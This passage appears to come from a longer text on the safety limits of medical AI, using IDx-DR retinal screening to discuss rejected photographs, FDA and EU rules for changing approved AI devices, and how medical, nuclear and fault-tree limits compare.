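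The burden of rejecting a photograph depends on how many specialists are available. Thailand wanted automated screening because it had too few, with 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Its target was to screen 60 per cent of those people each year. If one in five of those screened were referred because of a bad photograph, each specialist would receive 2,700 such patients a year.

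*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a change the researchers made in response. Eye specialists first examined the rejected photographs together with the patient's records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. This kept the limit on the software and reduced the burden on patients whose photographs fell outside it. Accepting worse photographs would have required new evidence of how often the system misses disease in them. Darkening the examination room would have removed part of the problem without changing the software.

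### Changing a limit after approval

The original IDx-DR approval included a plan for changes, in which IDx had to specify how large a technical change could be before it might significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A larger change requires a new 510(k) clearance, for which the company must show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In June 2021 the FDA cleared a later version, listed in Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), that was still limited to the same camera.

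Changing the camera required much more evidence. *LumineticsGo*, a newer system from the same company, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye, with less contrast and a smaller field of view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial of this system at eight primary care practices in 2023.

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and the expected benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan and does not alter the device's intended use, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

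A plan could, for example, allow a manufacturer to add similar cameras after testing each on new patients. Suppose a company also retrains its network and tries ten versions on the same 198 diseased patients, and all ten have a true sensitivity of 87 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 91 per cent on average by luck. The errors of similar networks usually overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but the company should still confirm the chosen version on patients it has not used before.

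The guidance also allows for versions that adapt to individual hospitals. These versions could work better with local cameras and patients, but a failure rate from one hospital would then be less informative about the others. In February 2026 the FDA's quality management rule adopted ISO 13485, an international standard that requires risk management and refers to ISO 14971 for more information, but the rule still does not require fault trees.

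In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation governs such changes. For the highest-risk devices, a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess devices) must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the prescribed conditions of use. For many other devices, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range, and the notified body decides what to assess. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the developer specifies them before the first assessment. This provision does not replace approval under the device rules, and the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

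### Medical, nuclear and fault-tree limits compared

Medical regulators can rely on trials of complete systems because the failures they tolerate are common enough to count. IDx-DR missed about one diseased patient in eight, and a trial with 198 diseased patients was enough to estimate that rate usefully. The car's limit of 10 double misses per million encounters is about 12,000 times stricter, so its developer would want to test the parts separately and combine the results in a fault tree.

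The FDA also weighed missed diagnoses against the benefit of finding disease in people who might otherwise have no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. A car that fails to brake offers the pedestrian no comparable benefit, so a fixed risk budget is easier to defend for a braking system.

The four questions asked about reactors have these answers for the three kinds of limit:

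| Question | Limit derived from a fault tree | Nuclear limit | Medical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables bound operation? | Conditions in the tree that a rule can exclude, such as heavy rain | Physical variables, and the availability of equipment | Purpose, patients, users and equipment; image quality; surroundings of the hardware |
| Where does the number come from? | A risk budget, and failure probabilities combined through minimal cut sets | Accident analysis with margins; partly fault trees | Performance targets and clinical trials, with benefits weighed against risks; equipment standards |
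| What happens when the system crosses the limit? | A monitor ends automated operation, if it detects the crossing | Automatic protection, timed repair or shutdown | The software withholds a result and the clinic retests or refers the patient; other limits depend on the user |
| How may the limit be changed? | The developer recalculates the tree with new evidence, and seeks approval where the law requires it | The regulator amends the licence | The manufacturer obtains a new clearance or follows a plan authorised in advance |
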